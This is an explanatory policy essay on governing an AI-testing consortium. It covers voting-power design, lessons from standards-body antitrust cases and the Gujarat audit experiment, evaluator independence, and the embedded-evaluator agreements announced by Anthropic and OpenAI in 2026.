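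Revenue is an especially poor measure for AI companies that haven't started selling. In 2020, the SEC exempted some low-revenue companies from the auditor's check despite their large public floats. GAO gives the example of biotechnology firms that develop products for years before they earn anything. The same exemption in a testing consortium would cover a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and was using a powerful model internally but had no customers.

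Duties scaled to capability match the danger most closely, but someone has to define the frontier. A large developer that controls the definition could exclude its own cheaper models or include a competitor's open model. 李 reports a concern that the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, whose membership is still undecided, could become a barrier to entry and keep some competitors, especially open-source developers, from helping set standards.

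A definition can also become outdated. Ball argues that a fixed threshold covers more models as the field advances, and eventually reaches small companies that may be unable to comply. Some thresholds also missed "reasoning" models, which owe much of their ability to extra training after the main training run. Ball prefers to regulate frontier companies as a whole, including their internal models and research practices. That would cover the laboratory with no customers, as long as someone had already recognized it as a frontier company. When he proposed this, Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes private oversight of AI companies.

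A definition that moves with the field, like the Frontier Model Forum's, can stop covering models that are still dangerous. A model that could help someone make a virus might need deep testing this year, while another company's equally dangerous model would escape it two years later because the field had moved on. For known hazards, a consortium should set a fixed threshold for each dangerous ability, even if more small companies cross it over time. It could add a moving threshold to look for new dangers in the most capable models.

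The best of the three designs is therefore to scale testing to capability and use company size only to decide who gets help with the cost. A developer that earns $50 million would take the same $5 million test as a much larger company with an equally dangerous model, but a shared fund could pay most of its bill. The fund would make the consortium more dependent on its richest members, so the fund would need its own safeguards.

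Smaller steps would also reduce gaming. If a model that scores 69 out of 100 on the qualifying test needs no further testing and one that scores 70 needs a $5 million test, a developer can save $5 million by losing one point. With five steps of $1 million each, staying just below a step saves only $1 million. Sarbanes-Oxley originally had a large step at $75 million, and a company that was covered could leave only after its revenue and float had both stayed below $25 million for two years. That gave companies close to $75 million another reason to stay below it.

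The SEC's proposal handles brief changes differently. Its test for the largest companies, as SEC staff describe it, averages the share price over ten trading days and requires a company to exceed the threshold two years in a row. Averaging would suit AI scores that vary between runs, but a two-year wait would be too long because a dangerous model needs testing before its release.

### What uniformity blocks

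Uniform rules can prevent private waivers, extra access for friendly evaluators, and tests that a coalition imposes only on its rivals. A proportionate rule keeps much of this protection if the same published formula applies to everyone, because no member can negotiate an exception. Most of the protection comes from banning exceptions, and identical burdens add little.

Even when the same rules apply to everyone, a developer can gain control by writing the formula, supplying the only expert who understands it, hiring the staff who apply it, or threatening to leave. A strict ban on exceptions can even help a developer that has secured a rule that suits it, because nobody else can get an exemption.

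Before each vote, the consortium's staff could publish an estimate of what the proposed rule would require each member to change and the cost as a share of that member's revenue. If the developer that proposed the rule would change nothing while five others would have to rebuild their testing, the consortium should get a second draft from someone else. The five would also need enough voting power to reject the first draft. Giving every member one vote wouldn't guarantee that, because companies have packed other standards bodies with friendly voters.

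## Dividing seats, votes and vetoes

A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose the invented consortium gives each developer one vote for every million dollars it pays, so the three large developers have 30 votes each and the five small ones have two each. A rule needs more than 50 of the 100 votes to pass. The small developers hold 10% of the votes but can never change a result, because any two large developers can pass a rule without them, and one large developer can't pass a rule even with all five.

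### Counting decisive votes

The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures this kind of power. To calculate it, list every possible coalition of members that might vote yes. A member is decisive in a coalition that wins with it and would lose without it. If dᵢ is the number of coalitions in which member i is decisive, its index is

βᵢ = dᵢ ÷ (d₁ + d₂ + … + dₙ)

Eight developers can form 2⁸ = 256 coalitions, counting the empty one. In the invented consortium, any two large developers together have 60 votes and win, whoever else joins them. One large developer with all five small ones has 40 votes and loses. A large developer is therefore decisive when exactly one of the other two large developers is on its side, which happens in 2 × 2⁵ = 64 coalitions. The small developers are never decisive, so the three large ones account for all 192 decisive cases and each has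 an index of one third.

Raising the number of votes needed changes this, but not in a steady direction:

| Votes needed, out of 100 | Smallest winning coalitions | Power of the three large | Power of the five small |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | Any two large | 100% | 0% |
| More than 60 | Two large and one small, or three large | 92.6% | 7.4% |
| More than two-thirds | Two large and four small, or three large | 65.5% | 34.5% |
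| More than 90 | Three large and one small | 94.9% | 5.1% |

Under a two-thirds rule, the small developers' share of the power is more than three times their share of the votes, but the three large developers can still pass anything they agree on. If the threshold is above 90, each large developer has a veto.

A member's departure can also redistribute power by accident. If one large developer left and a rule needed more than half of the remaining 70 votes, one large developer could win a vote with the support of any three small ones. The small developers' combined power would rise from zero to 48%. A consortium that ties votes to fees should recalculate the index whenever its fees or membership change.

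The index treats all coalitions as equally likely, which is unrealistic because three large developers with similar products will often vote together. It also does not measure a member's power to set the agenda or threaten to leave. It is better at identifying members whose votes can never change the result than at predicting who will win.

### One vote each, or two majorities

Giving each developer one vote and requiring five votes to pass a rule creates the opposite problem, because the five small developers could always outvote the three large ones. The small developers pay a tenth of the budget, but they could decide how to spend all of it and which tests the large developers must take. The large developers would then have a good reason to leave.

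A better arrangement requires two majorities. Suppose the invented consortium adds seven independent seats, held by people with no financial tie to any developer, and passes a rule only if at least five of the eight developers and four of the seven independents vote for it. The three large developers can't pass a rule alone because they still need votes from two small developers and four independents. They also can't block a rule alone, because the five small developers can provide all the developer votes it needs.

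| Voting rule | Three large developers | Five small developers | Seven independents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes equal to millions paid, more than 50 needed | 100% | 0% | No seats |
| One vote each, five of eight needed | 37.5% | 62.5% | No seats |
| Two majorities | 21.7% | 36.2% | 42.1% |

The two majorities give the large developers a protection that one vote each doesn't, because the small developers can't impose a rule without persuading four independents. The large developers may still object that their combined index is lowest under this arrangement. The consortium could also let any three developers send a proposal back once, for 30 days, with written evidence against it. Giving every large developer a permanent veto would let the most reluctant company set the standard, as it would under unanimity.

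FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, has both groups on one board. Thomas (2026) explains in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Securities and Exchange Commission requires a majority of FINRA's directors to be independent of the industry. The Commission demanded more varied boards, including seats for the public, after a 1994 scandal in which Nasdaq dealers kept their profit margins wide by avoiding certain price quotes.

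Thomas, a Harvard law student, proposes a similar board for AI. Every member company would have a seat, and a government agency would have to approve the independent directors. With eight developers, the board would need at least nine independent directors to give them a majority, for a total of 17 seats. If a rule needs nine votes to pass, the independents can pass one that every developer opposes. But if all eight developers vote together, they need only one independent to join them, compared with four under the two majorities.

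FINRA can risk outvoting the industry because brokerage firms must belong to it to trade securities. Developers can choose whether to join a voluntary consortium, so it needs rules that a majority of them will accept. FINRA also has more than 3,000 member firms, too many for each to have a director. Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen members, and acknowledges that such a small membership concentrates power.

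### A boiler code turned against a competitor

Votes matter less if one official can decide what a rule means, as happened in the case behind the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982). The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) had more than 90,000 members and published over 400 codes and standards. Its boiler code was officially advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. One paragraph required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water gets too low, because the boiler can otherwise explode.

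McDonnell & Miller had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In the mid-1960s Hydrolevel began selling one with a time delay, and in early 1971 it won over the Brooklyn Union Gas Company, an important McDonnell & Miller customer. John James, a McDonnell & Miller vice president, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and his colleagues met the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, and agreed to ask ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code. James and Hardin helped draft the inquiry letter, wording it to get a negative answer. Another McDonnell & Miller vice president sent it.

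ASME's staff passed the letter to Hardin, as usual. He could reply without consulting the subcommittee as long as he treated the reply as unofficial, so he answered a question he had helped to write. He said that a time delay gave no positive assurance that the water would stay above a dangerous level. An appeals court later pointed out that this didn't follow, because the device could be placed high enough to allow for the delay. An ASME employee signed the reply without checking it and sent it on ASME stationery. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

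Hydrolevel learned of the reply months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. The subcommittee voted to confirm part of the original answer, and James, who had become its chairman, reported this to the main committee. ASME wrote to Hydrolevel in June 1972 that the code did not forbid time delays, but it ended the letter with a warning that James had suggested. Customers remained wary. In 1974, after a newspaper article about the affair, an ASME committee investigated and concluded that all the officials had acted properly. It never discovered James's part in the letter, which became public only when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, but before the trial it sold everything, except the lawsuit, for salvage value.

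The justices upheld ASME's liability under antitrust law by six votes to three. Five of the six agreed on a broad rule that a standards body is liable when its officials use the authority it appears to have given them, even if it did not approve their conduct or gain from it. ASME argued that it should be liable only for acts it had approved or that were meant to benefit it. The majority replied that requiring approval would encourage ASME to know as little as possible about its officials.

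The dissenters thought this was unfair to a nonprofit that received 20,000 to 30,000 inquiries a year about the boiler code alone. The trial court had ordered ASME to pay more than $7 million, but the appeals court had already found that excessive and ordered a new calculation. McDonnell & Miller, which had gained from the scheme, settled for $725,000. The dissenters had a point about who paid, but ASME had left itself exposed by letting one person answer code inquiries alone.

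A consortium should therefore protect the interpretation of a rule as carefully as the vote on it. At least two people with no stake in the result should approve each interpretation, and the published version should name everyone who helped write the question or the answer. ASME began publishing its written inquiries and interpretations after the affair, and when it reviewed them it found a few that needed technical corrections.

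*Standards and anti competitive behavior the hydrolevel case* (2011), from the American Society of Civil Engineers, defends participation by people with a personal interest, provided the committee is balanced and everyone discloses those interests. That is sensible, but a list of employers would not have stopped this scheme. ASME could see that McDonnell & Miller had sent the letter, but didn't know that the official answering the letter had helped to write it.

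The consortium should also ask how a developer rewards the people it sends. In 1973 a McDonnell & Miller executive recommended keeping James, citing his "skill in influencing the various code making bodies" and the company's market share of more than 70%. A developer should have to certify that its representatives' pay and promotion don't depend on winning decisions in its favor.

### A packed vote

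Allied Tube & Conduit, the largest US maker of steel conduit (the tubing that carries electrical wires through buildings), broke the law even though it followed a standards body's voting rules. The National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), a private organization, decides which types of conduit its National Electrical Code permits, and many state and local governments adopt that code as law. In 1978 a competitor, Carlon, owned by Indian Head, asked the NFPA to permit its plastic conduit.

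An expert panel approved the request in December 1979, leaving the final choice to a simple majority of members at the next annual meeting. Allied and other steel companies signed up new members to vote against it. Allied paid the dues and expenses of 155 people, according to the *Brief of the United States and the Federal Trade Commission Amicus Curiae*.

Allied's own lawyer gave more details in the U.S. Supreme Court oral argument in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corporation vs. Indian Head, Inc* (1988). The recruits included employees, sales agents and the wife of a sales director. The NFPA had 31,500 members, and anyone who had belonged for 30 days could vote. With the other companies' recruits, the steel side had 230 votes, and the plastic conduit lost by 394 to 390. Assuming all the recruits voted no, it would have won by 390 to 164 without them. Only about 2.5% of the membership voted, so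 a few hundred people could decide the matter.

Carlon appealed within the NFPA, lost, and sued Allied. The jury found that the packing had "subverted" the process, although Carlon had received a full and effective appeal. It awarded $3.8 million, which was tripled under antitrust law. The trial judge set the verdict aside because antitrust law doesn't apply to genuine attempts to influence legislation, and he considered the NFPA similar to a legislature.

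In *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected that defense by seven votes to two. The NFPA was a private association whose members included companies with an economic reason to restrain competition, and it didn't become a legislature because governments routinely adopted its code. Allied's literal compliance with the NFPA's rules didn't excuse it either. Private standards can benefit competition only if there are safeguards against bias by members with something to gain, and an association can't make anticompetitive conduct lawful by adopting rules that lack them.

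One justice had suggested during the argument that people would call the same tactic clever politics at the Iowa caucuses. Carlon's lawyer accepted that steel companies could argue against plastic conduit, share accurate data and publish a joint pamphlet. When asked about phoning existing members and urging them to attend, he said this would probably not have been subversion. A similar rule could work for a consortium, allowing members to persuade existing voters and get them to the meeting but not to sign up new ones for the occasion.

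Allied may also have been partly right about safety. Its lawyer pointed to evidence that the plastic conduit was hazardous in a fire, and when the NFPA approved it in 1984, it did so only for buildings of up to three stories. Such a hazard would have been a good reason to restrict the conduit in 1980. But the recruits were there to vote no whatever the evidence, so the NFPA could learn nothing about the hazard from their votes.

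### Fixing the list of voters

A consortium should settle who can vote before anyone knows what the vote will be about. The NFPA now requires 180 days of membership instead of 30, according to Hoey (2021), *Register by to become an NFPA Member and vote*. The longer period would have shut out anyone who joined after the panel approved the plastic conduit, because at most 171 days separated the approval from the vote on May 20, 1980. It wouldn't have stopped a company that began recruiting when Carlon made its request in 1978. IAPMO, a plumbing and mechanical code organization, requires 365 days of membership and registration 120 days before the vote.

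The NFPA has also limited what a group can achieve by packing a meeting. At the opening of its 2024 technical meeting, it told members that their votes were recommendations to its Standards Council, which would decide on the entire record (NFPA, 2024). This makes packing a meeting less effective but shifts the contest for influence to the council, so the rules for choosing the council matter more. In an older conduct guide, the NFPA asks participants to follow the rules "both in letter and in spirit". A consortium should adopt similar wording because it can't foresee every loophole, but only independents should decide whether someone has broken the spirit of a rule.

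Large developers could gain control of a small consortium by bringing in friendly companies as voting members. In the invented consortium, the three large developers could encourage four allies to join at $2 million a year each. The consortium would then have 12 developers, and the large developers and their allies would hold exactly the seven votes needed for a majority. The four memberships would cost $8 million a year in total, less than a tenth of what the large developers already pay. A new member should therefore wait a year to vote, and should never vote on a proposal filed before it joined.

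The three large developers in the invented consortium need only one small developer to side with them to block a rule. They would most easily win over one that rents its computers from them or has sold them a large stake. Companies under common control should share one vote. The consortium could apply the same rule where one member owns more than 10% of another or supplies more than a quarter of its computing power. These figures are arbitrary, but publishing limits in advance is better than arguing about them during a close vote.

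Ownership can change while a decision is under way. When Hardin and James planned their letter, the conglomerate ITT already had a controlling interest in Hardin's employer, an insurance company. Within the year, ITT also acquired McDonnell & Miller. A member should have to report such a deal when signing it and immediately lose the extra vote.

### Nominating, paying and removing independents

A rule against financial ties would not stop developers from filling every independent seat with agreeable people, so they should have no vote on who gets those seats. Thomas's proposed agency could approve candidates, but a consortium without a government supervisor needs other bodies to do so. In the invented consortium, scientific academies could choose two independent members, governments that rely on the test results could choose two, and consumer and civil liberties groups could choose two. These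 six could pick the seventh from open applications. A developer would then have to win over at least two of the three sets of nominators to gain four friendly votes.

Evaluators know the subject well, but many earn money from developers and so can't hold an independent seat. The consortium could let them propose rules and speak at meetings without a vote. Or it could make them members, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues proposed, and create a third class of seats for them. It would then have to decide whether evaluators could block rules about their own accreditation.

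Independents need enough pay to do the work properly. If seven independents each received $150,000 a year for a part-time post, they would cost $1.05 million, or about 1% of the hypothetical consortium's budget. The consortium should pay them all the same amount and fix it before each term, so that nobody can cut it after an unwelcome vote.

Limiting independent members to a single six-year term would remove the temptation to please whoever controls reappointment. But members would leave just when they know most, so their terms should end in different years. The other independents should be able to remove a colleague for listed reasons, such as hiding a financial tie, leaking secrets or repeatedly missing meetings. Removal could reasonably require five of the other six votes. Developers could submit a complaint but not vote on it.

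Cooling-off periods should apply both before and after an independent serves. An independent might have to spend two years away from developers before appointment, sell any shares in them, and accept no job or consulting work from them for two years after leaving. These periods can be longer than would be practical for testers, because the consortium has to find only seven independents. It could also pay them half their fee during the two years after they leave, which would make it easier for people without savings to serve.

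### Who steps aside

Every developer has an interest in general rules about testing, so requiring interested members to step aside would leave no developer able to vote. For these rules, disclosing the interest has to suffice. When a decision concerns one company's model, that company wants a good result and its competitors may want a bad one, so the invented consortium could leave the decision to three of its seven independents, drawn by lot.

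People with a conflict of interest have to step aside from more than the vote. In the Hydrolevel affair, James did much of his damage by drafting, reporting to the main committee and suggesting the final warning. They should give evidence in writing, like any outsider, then stay out of the drafting and the discussion. The same exclusion should apply to any appeal.

A fixed voting threshold can also give a recusal the same effect as a vote against. If two of the invented consortium's eight developers recuse themselves and a proposal still needs five votes, five of the remaining six must support it. Requiring more than half of those still eligible lowers the number to four.

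### The agenda and emergencies

Whoever decides the order of votes can sometimes choose the winner. Suppose the eight developers in the hypothetical consortium are choosing among three drafts of a rule, and a draft needs five votes to defeat another.

| Developers | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three large | A | B | C |
| Three small | B | C | A |
| Two small | C | A | B |

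Draft A beats B by five votes to three, B beats C by six to two, and C beats A by five to three. If the developers first vote between B and C, B wins that vote but then loses to A. The large developers prefer this outcome. If they start with A and B, C wins overall, and if they start with A and C, B does. A chair who knows everyone's preferences can therefore get any of the three drafts adopted by choosing which pair to put to a vote first.

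An independent should chair the meetings, but that alone isn't enough. When there are three competing drafts, the consortium could hold a vote between each pair and let the independents choose if no draft beats both of the others. It should also let any two developers or any two independents add a proposal to the agenda and guarantee a vote on it within 60 days. Otherwise, a chair could block a proposal by never scheduling it.

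Emergencies need a faster procedure. If testers find a way around safeguards that works on several companies' models, the consortium can't wait two months to warn those companies. According to Thomas, minor or uncontroversial changes to FINRA's rules take effect on publication, and the Securities and Exchange Commission then has 60 days to reverse them. Thomas would use a similar fast track for updates to AI testing benchmarks. That seems too permissive, because a new benchmark can change which models need the most expensive tests.

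A narrower emergency power would let two independents and the consortium's director issue a warning, suspend a tester's access or require an urgent test. The order would expire after 14 days unless both majorities confirmed it. It could not be renewed on the same facts or change a permanent threshold. The consortium would have to hear an affected company within two days, because a rival might use a false alarm to delay the company's product. Every order should be published within a day, with only dangerous details removed. ASME's experience shows why these checks are needed. Its unofficial replies were a reasonable way to handle thousands of questions, but the lack of review let Hardin abuse them.

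### When independents don't know enough

Critics of independent seats can reasonably say that outsiders won't understand what they are voting on. Important facts about an unreleased model are secret, and people learn others only by working on such models. Independents may then approve whatever the consortium's staff recommend, which gives the staff power that voting indices don't measure. ASME said in its defense that Hardin had sent copies of his reply to the chairman and vice chairman of the main committee, but the justices found no sign that either had examined it carefully.

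Thomas would have the companies lend research and safety staff to the technical committees that write audit rules, so that the committees can draw on their knowledge. This would help, but James was also a company expert on a technical committee. The staff should explain and draft, while someone else chairs the committee and answers questions about what its rules mean.

Independents also need experts who work only for them. Four analysts at $400,000 each would cost the invented consortium $1.6 million a year, or 1.6% of its budget. The analysts could check the staff's calculations and order a second opinion from an evaluator not involved in the original test. At least three of the seven independents should have hands-on experience testing AI systems. This requirement and the cooling-off period would shrink the pool of candidates, so the consortium might have to recruit from universities and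 from other safety-critical fields such as aviation.

Before each vote, staff should give the independents at least two options, the best evidence against the option staff recommend, and a list of what the developer declined to disclose. If information is missing, the independents should be able to postpone the vote until the developer supplies it. If the vote is on relaxing a test, the existing test should stay in force during the delay, so that the developer can't gain by withholding information.

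## Paying testers, assigning them and letting them publish

The independent members of a consortium's board can vote only on what testers tell them, and a developer that picks its own tester can drop it after a harsh report. For example, a tester might expect four more yearly contracts from a developer, worth $1 million each. If it thinks a harsh report would raise the chance of losing all four by 25 percentage points, reporting candidly would cost it an expected $1 million in revenue.

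A developer's choice of evaluator can bias results even when every evaluator reports honestly. For example, three evaluators might use methods that catch a serious fault in 30%, 50% and 70% of the models that have one. A developer that always hires the first would learn of 30% of its serious faults, while a random choice among the three would reveal 50% on average.

Refusing payment solves only part of this, because an evaluator still can't do its work if it loses access to developers' models. METR is funded by donations and takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its website. But developers give it access to their models and free tokens, the units used to measure model usage. METR has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies, NPR reported.

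### The trial in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to change these incentives comes from a two-year field experiment on factory pollution audits, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Since 1996, the state's High Court had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in its air and water, and reported to the plant and the regulator. The system already had safeguards. An audit team needed a new certificate every two years and could audit at most 15 plants a year. An audit firm couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

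Everyone involved still considered the audits unreliable. Among plants that reported what they paid, the average was about 24,000 rupees, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors often skipped some of the measurements.

The study covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw put 233 of them under a reformed system, and the other 240 kept the old one. The reform had four parts:

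- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor. More auditors volunteered than the study needed, so each audit firm got plants in proportion to its capacity.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges returned unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor's visit. The colleges were not allowed to audit this class of plant, so they weren't competing for the work.
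- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the repeated ones. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

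| Outcome | Old system | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor falsely reports that a reading meets the standard | 29% | 23 percentage points lower, a fall of 80% |
| Auditors' readings compared with the repeated ones | 0.30 standard deviations too low | 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Plants' actual pollution | Baseline for comparison | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Auditors greatly underreported violations for some pollutants. Under the old system, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, when the true figure was 59%, according to a research summary by Duflo and colleagues.

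In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. The improvement remained when the researchers compared the same auditors across the two groups, so better auditors don't explain it. Pollution fell most at the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest audit because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit.

Because the researchers introduced the reform as a package, they couldn't measure how much each part contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped by itself. They also argue that the parts depend on one another. For example, if plants can still choose their auditors, an auditor still benefits from a reputation for leniency, even when someone repeats its readings. Between 26% and 36% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, so the results on honesty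 cover only the plants that filed one.

### What carries over to AI

AI testing has much the same conflict of interest, so the trial is a good argument against letting developers choose or pay their testers. It is weaker evidence of how well the other parts would work.

Two good evaluators may get different results from the same model because one thought of a better attack, whereas two measurements of a chimney's emissions taken within days of each other should be similar. If evaluators' pay depended on agreement, one that found a rare fault would lose money whenever the other missed it. A consortium should pay a flat fee and investigate why results differ. It should drop an evaluator from its list only for careless or dishonest work.

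AI testers are also scarcer than auditors in Gujarat, where 42 audit firms worked on the sample in the first year in just two regions of the state. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that a few dozen organizations worldwide evaluate AI. The number that can test for any particular danger is smaller.

The biggest difference is the developer's control over the thing being tested. Gujarat's plants knew the dates of the auditors' visits and could run their filters harder on those days, but they couldn't stop a college from sampling the same pipe later. A developer supplies the model, the servers and the records, and can change the model before anyone repeats a test.

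A consortium could reduce this problem by requiring the developer to keep a frozen copy of the tested version for a year. The consortium would hold a digital fingerprint of that copy, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. An evaluator with standing access could then repeat a test without warning and know the model was the same.

The trial's result on pollution is the hardest to apply to AI. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant or cut off its electricity. A voluntary consortium has no similar powers, so honest reports might not lead to safer models.

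### A common pool and longer contracts

Developers can pay a levy, set by a published formula, into a central pool from which the consortium's staff pay the evaluators. A developer then can't reduce an evaluator's fee after a bad result, though a large developer still has leverage over the consortium itself.

Staff should set fees from an independent estimate of what the work costs. Fees that are too low can lead to poor work, as the cheap audits in Gujarat show. The consortium should treat free computing like cash, because a developer could otherwise reward a friendly evaluator with a generous supply of tokens. It could count tokens toward the developer's levy at a published price and distribute them itself.

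Current funding is small compared with the cost of embedding evaluators' staff inside developers. The Frontier Model Forum's AI Safety Fund gave its latest 11 recipients an average of about $470,000 each. The invented consortium pays an analyst $400,000 a year, so an embedded team of six would cost $2.4 million a year, and two such teams at each of the three large developers would cost $14.4 million. The consortium could afford this, but most evaluators could not raise that much through grants the size of the Fund's.

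Contracts should last long enough for an evaluator to stay in business after publishing an unwelcome report. A three-year contract would let it hire permanent staff, provided the contract's funding is secure. Developers could commit for the same three years and pay each year in advance. If the invented consortium also saved $10 million a year, after three years it could replace one large developer's contribution for a year. Until then it would do 10% less of everything, a serious drawback when testing is already short of time and people.

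### Choosing testers by lot

Random assignment works best with many qualified evaluators. The table assumes that two of those on the list are lenient.

| Qualified evaluators | Chance that a single tester is lenient | Chance that both are, if the consortium draws two |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 33% |
| 6 | 33% | 7% |
| 12 | 17% | 1.5% |

When only three evaluators are qualified in a subject, drawing lots prevents the developer from choosing among them but doesn't make a lenient test unlikely. Paying to train new evaluators in that subject would do more good than refining the lottery. When only one organization is qualified, the consortium should ask a government institute to check that organization's work.

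The draw should include only evaluators with the right skills and enough available staff. A developer could object to the chosen evaluator on a published ground, such as a financial conflict, but it shouldn't be able to veto one without such a ground. Otherwise, with three names on the list, two vetoes would let it choose its own evaluator.

Developers can reasonably complain that a random newcomer will waste time learning how their systems work, and rotation repeats the problem with each new team. But evaluators who work beside the same engineers for years may become reluctant to embarrass them. One compromise is to let an embedded organization stay for up to three years, with a month's overlap before its successor takes over, while a lottery picks a separate team for each major release. The consortium has to choose the successor. Gujarat's old audit system also had a three-year limit, but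 each plant picked its next auditor, so auditors still had an incentive to be lenient.

### Repeating tests and banning other business

Repeating 20% of tests, as Gujarat did, is a sensible starting point. If the hypothetical consortium paid for 40 tests a year at $1 million each, repeating eight would cost another $8 million. An evaluator that softened five reports would face a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that a second team would repeat at least one of those tests. The second team shouldn't know the first result or stand to gain the first team's contracts. University laboratories and government institutes would suit this work, as engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

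An evaluator's other business with a developer can undo all of these protections. In mid-September 2026, Anthropic announced the field's first embedded evaluation partnership, with the consulting firm Accenture. NPR pointed out that Accenture was already working with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to businesses, and that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Accenture could lose much more than an evaluation fee if its evaluators upset Anthropic, though they may still do excellent work.

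A ban should cover consulting, sales agreements, investments and takeover talks, and it should apply to the whole company, including departments that do no testing. It should include takeover talks because a developer may want to buy an evaluator with useful technology. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a report that OpenAI considered paying more than $5 billion for Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. OpenAI later chose Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors.

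Personal ties are harder to ban. METR disclosed in one evaluation that some of the people directly involved had close personal relationships with AI company staff, and that it worked from a research center that also hosted some of those companies' employees. A consortium could require testers to disclose such ties and also bar anyone from testing a developer that employs their partner or housemate.

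### The AI Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On September 18, 2026, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) in a personal capacity. Several signatories run organizations that evaluate AI, so they have firsthand knowledge of bad terms and a stake in improving them.

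**Independence.** Evaluators should have full editorial control, and should disclose and reduce their conflicts of interest. Frontier developers shouldn't own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on what they find. These rules would probably rule out a firm in Accenture's position. A developer could still choose an evaluator, pay it a flat fee and not renew the contract, so a consortium also needs a pool and a lottery.

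**Different viewpoints.** Each developer should embed several organizations, each with deep expertise in a different area of risk. Evaluators should be free to say where they disagree with one another or with the developer's staff. A single agreed report can hide that one of three teams thought a model was dangerous.

**Transparency.** Evaluators should disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. Developers should limit confidentiality agreements and let evaluators speak to the company's board promptly and without a filter. They should also allow evaluators to publish findings and evidence after a time-limited redaction process that protects only critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. The letter doesn't specify who decides whether an interest is critical, which matters a great deal because "intellectual property" could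 cover nearly everything a developer knows about its models.

**Protection from retaliation.** A developer shouldn't punish evaluators for using reasonable methods or reaching unflattering conclusions. Evaluators need secure funding and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. This condition covers only evaluators, but the developer's employees who give them damaging information need protection at least as much.

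**Access.** Evaluators should have access to the same relevant systems, data, tools and offices as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except for data belonging to customers and other outsiders. They should also be able to talk candidly with relevant staff one-to-one. The comparison with senior employees is useful because it can be checked. For example, if the company's own risk team can read a training log and the embedded evaluator can't, the company hasn't met this standard.

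The signatories call the list incomplete and want embedded evaluation to add to broader oversight, including access for other researchers, rather than replace it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and how it trained them. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same day that his company would do the same.

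In public, Amodei argued that evaluators should publish key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI called for editorial independence, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. But NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, reports that in negotiations both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic later became more open, according to a person familiar with the talks.

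Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on October 15. OpenAI signed with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on November 16. The terms for METR at Anthropic and Apollo at OpenAI differ considerably:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have, without customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Information about agreed claims, models and periods |
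| Publication | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |

Anthropic gives other evaluators fewer rights. SecureBio, which is reviewing a chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one of Anthropic's risk reports, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. This may be a sensible trial period, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to write a review that Anthropic will like.

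Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets a standard of independence under which evaluators shouldn't own the company's shares or depend on it financially or operationally. METR doesn't take Anthropic's money, but no evaluator can examine unreleased models without depending on the developer for access. SE Gyges, an AI blogger, had already objected in September that Anthropic could revoke METR's authority whenever it liked, and *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not. A consortium could meet much of this objection by making embedded access a condition of membership, so that a developer couldn't end one evaluator's access without leaving the consortium.

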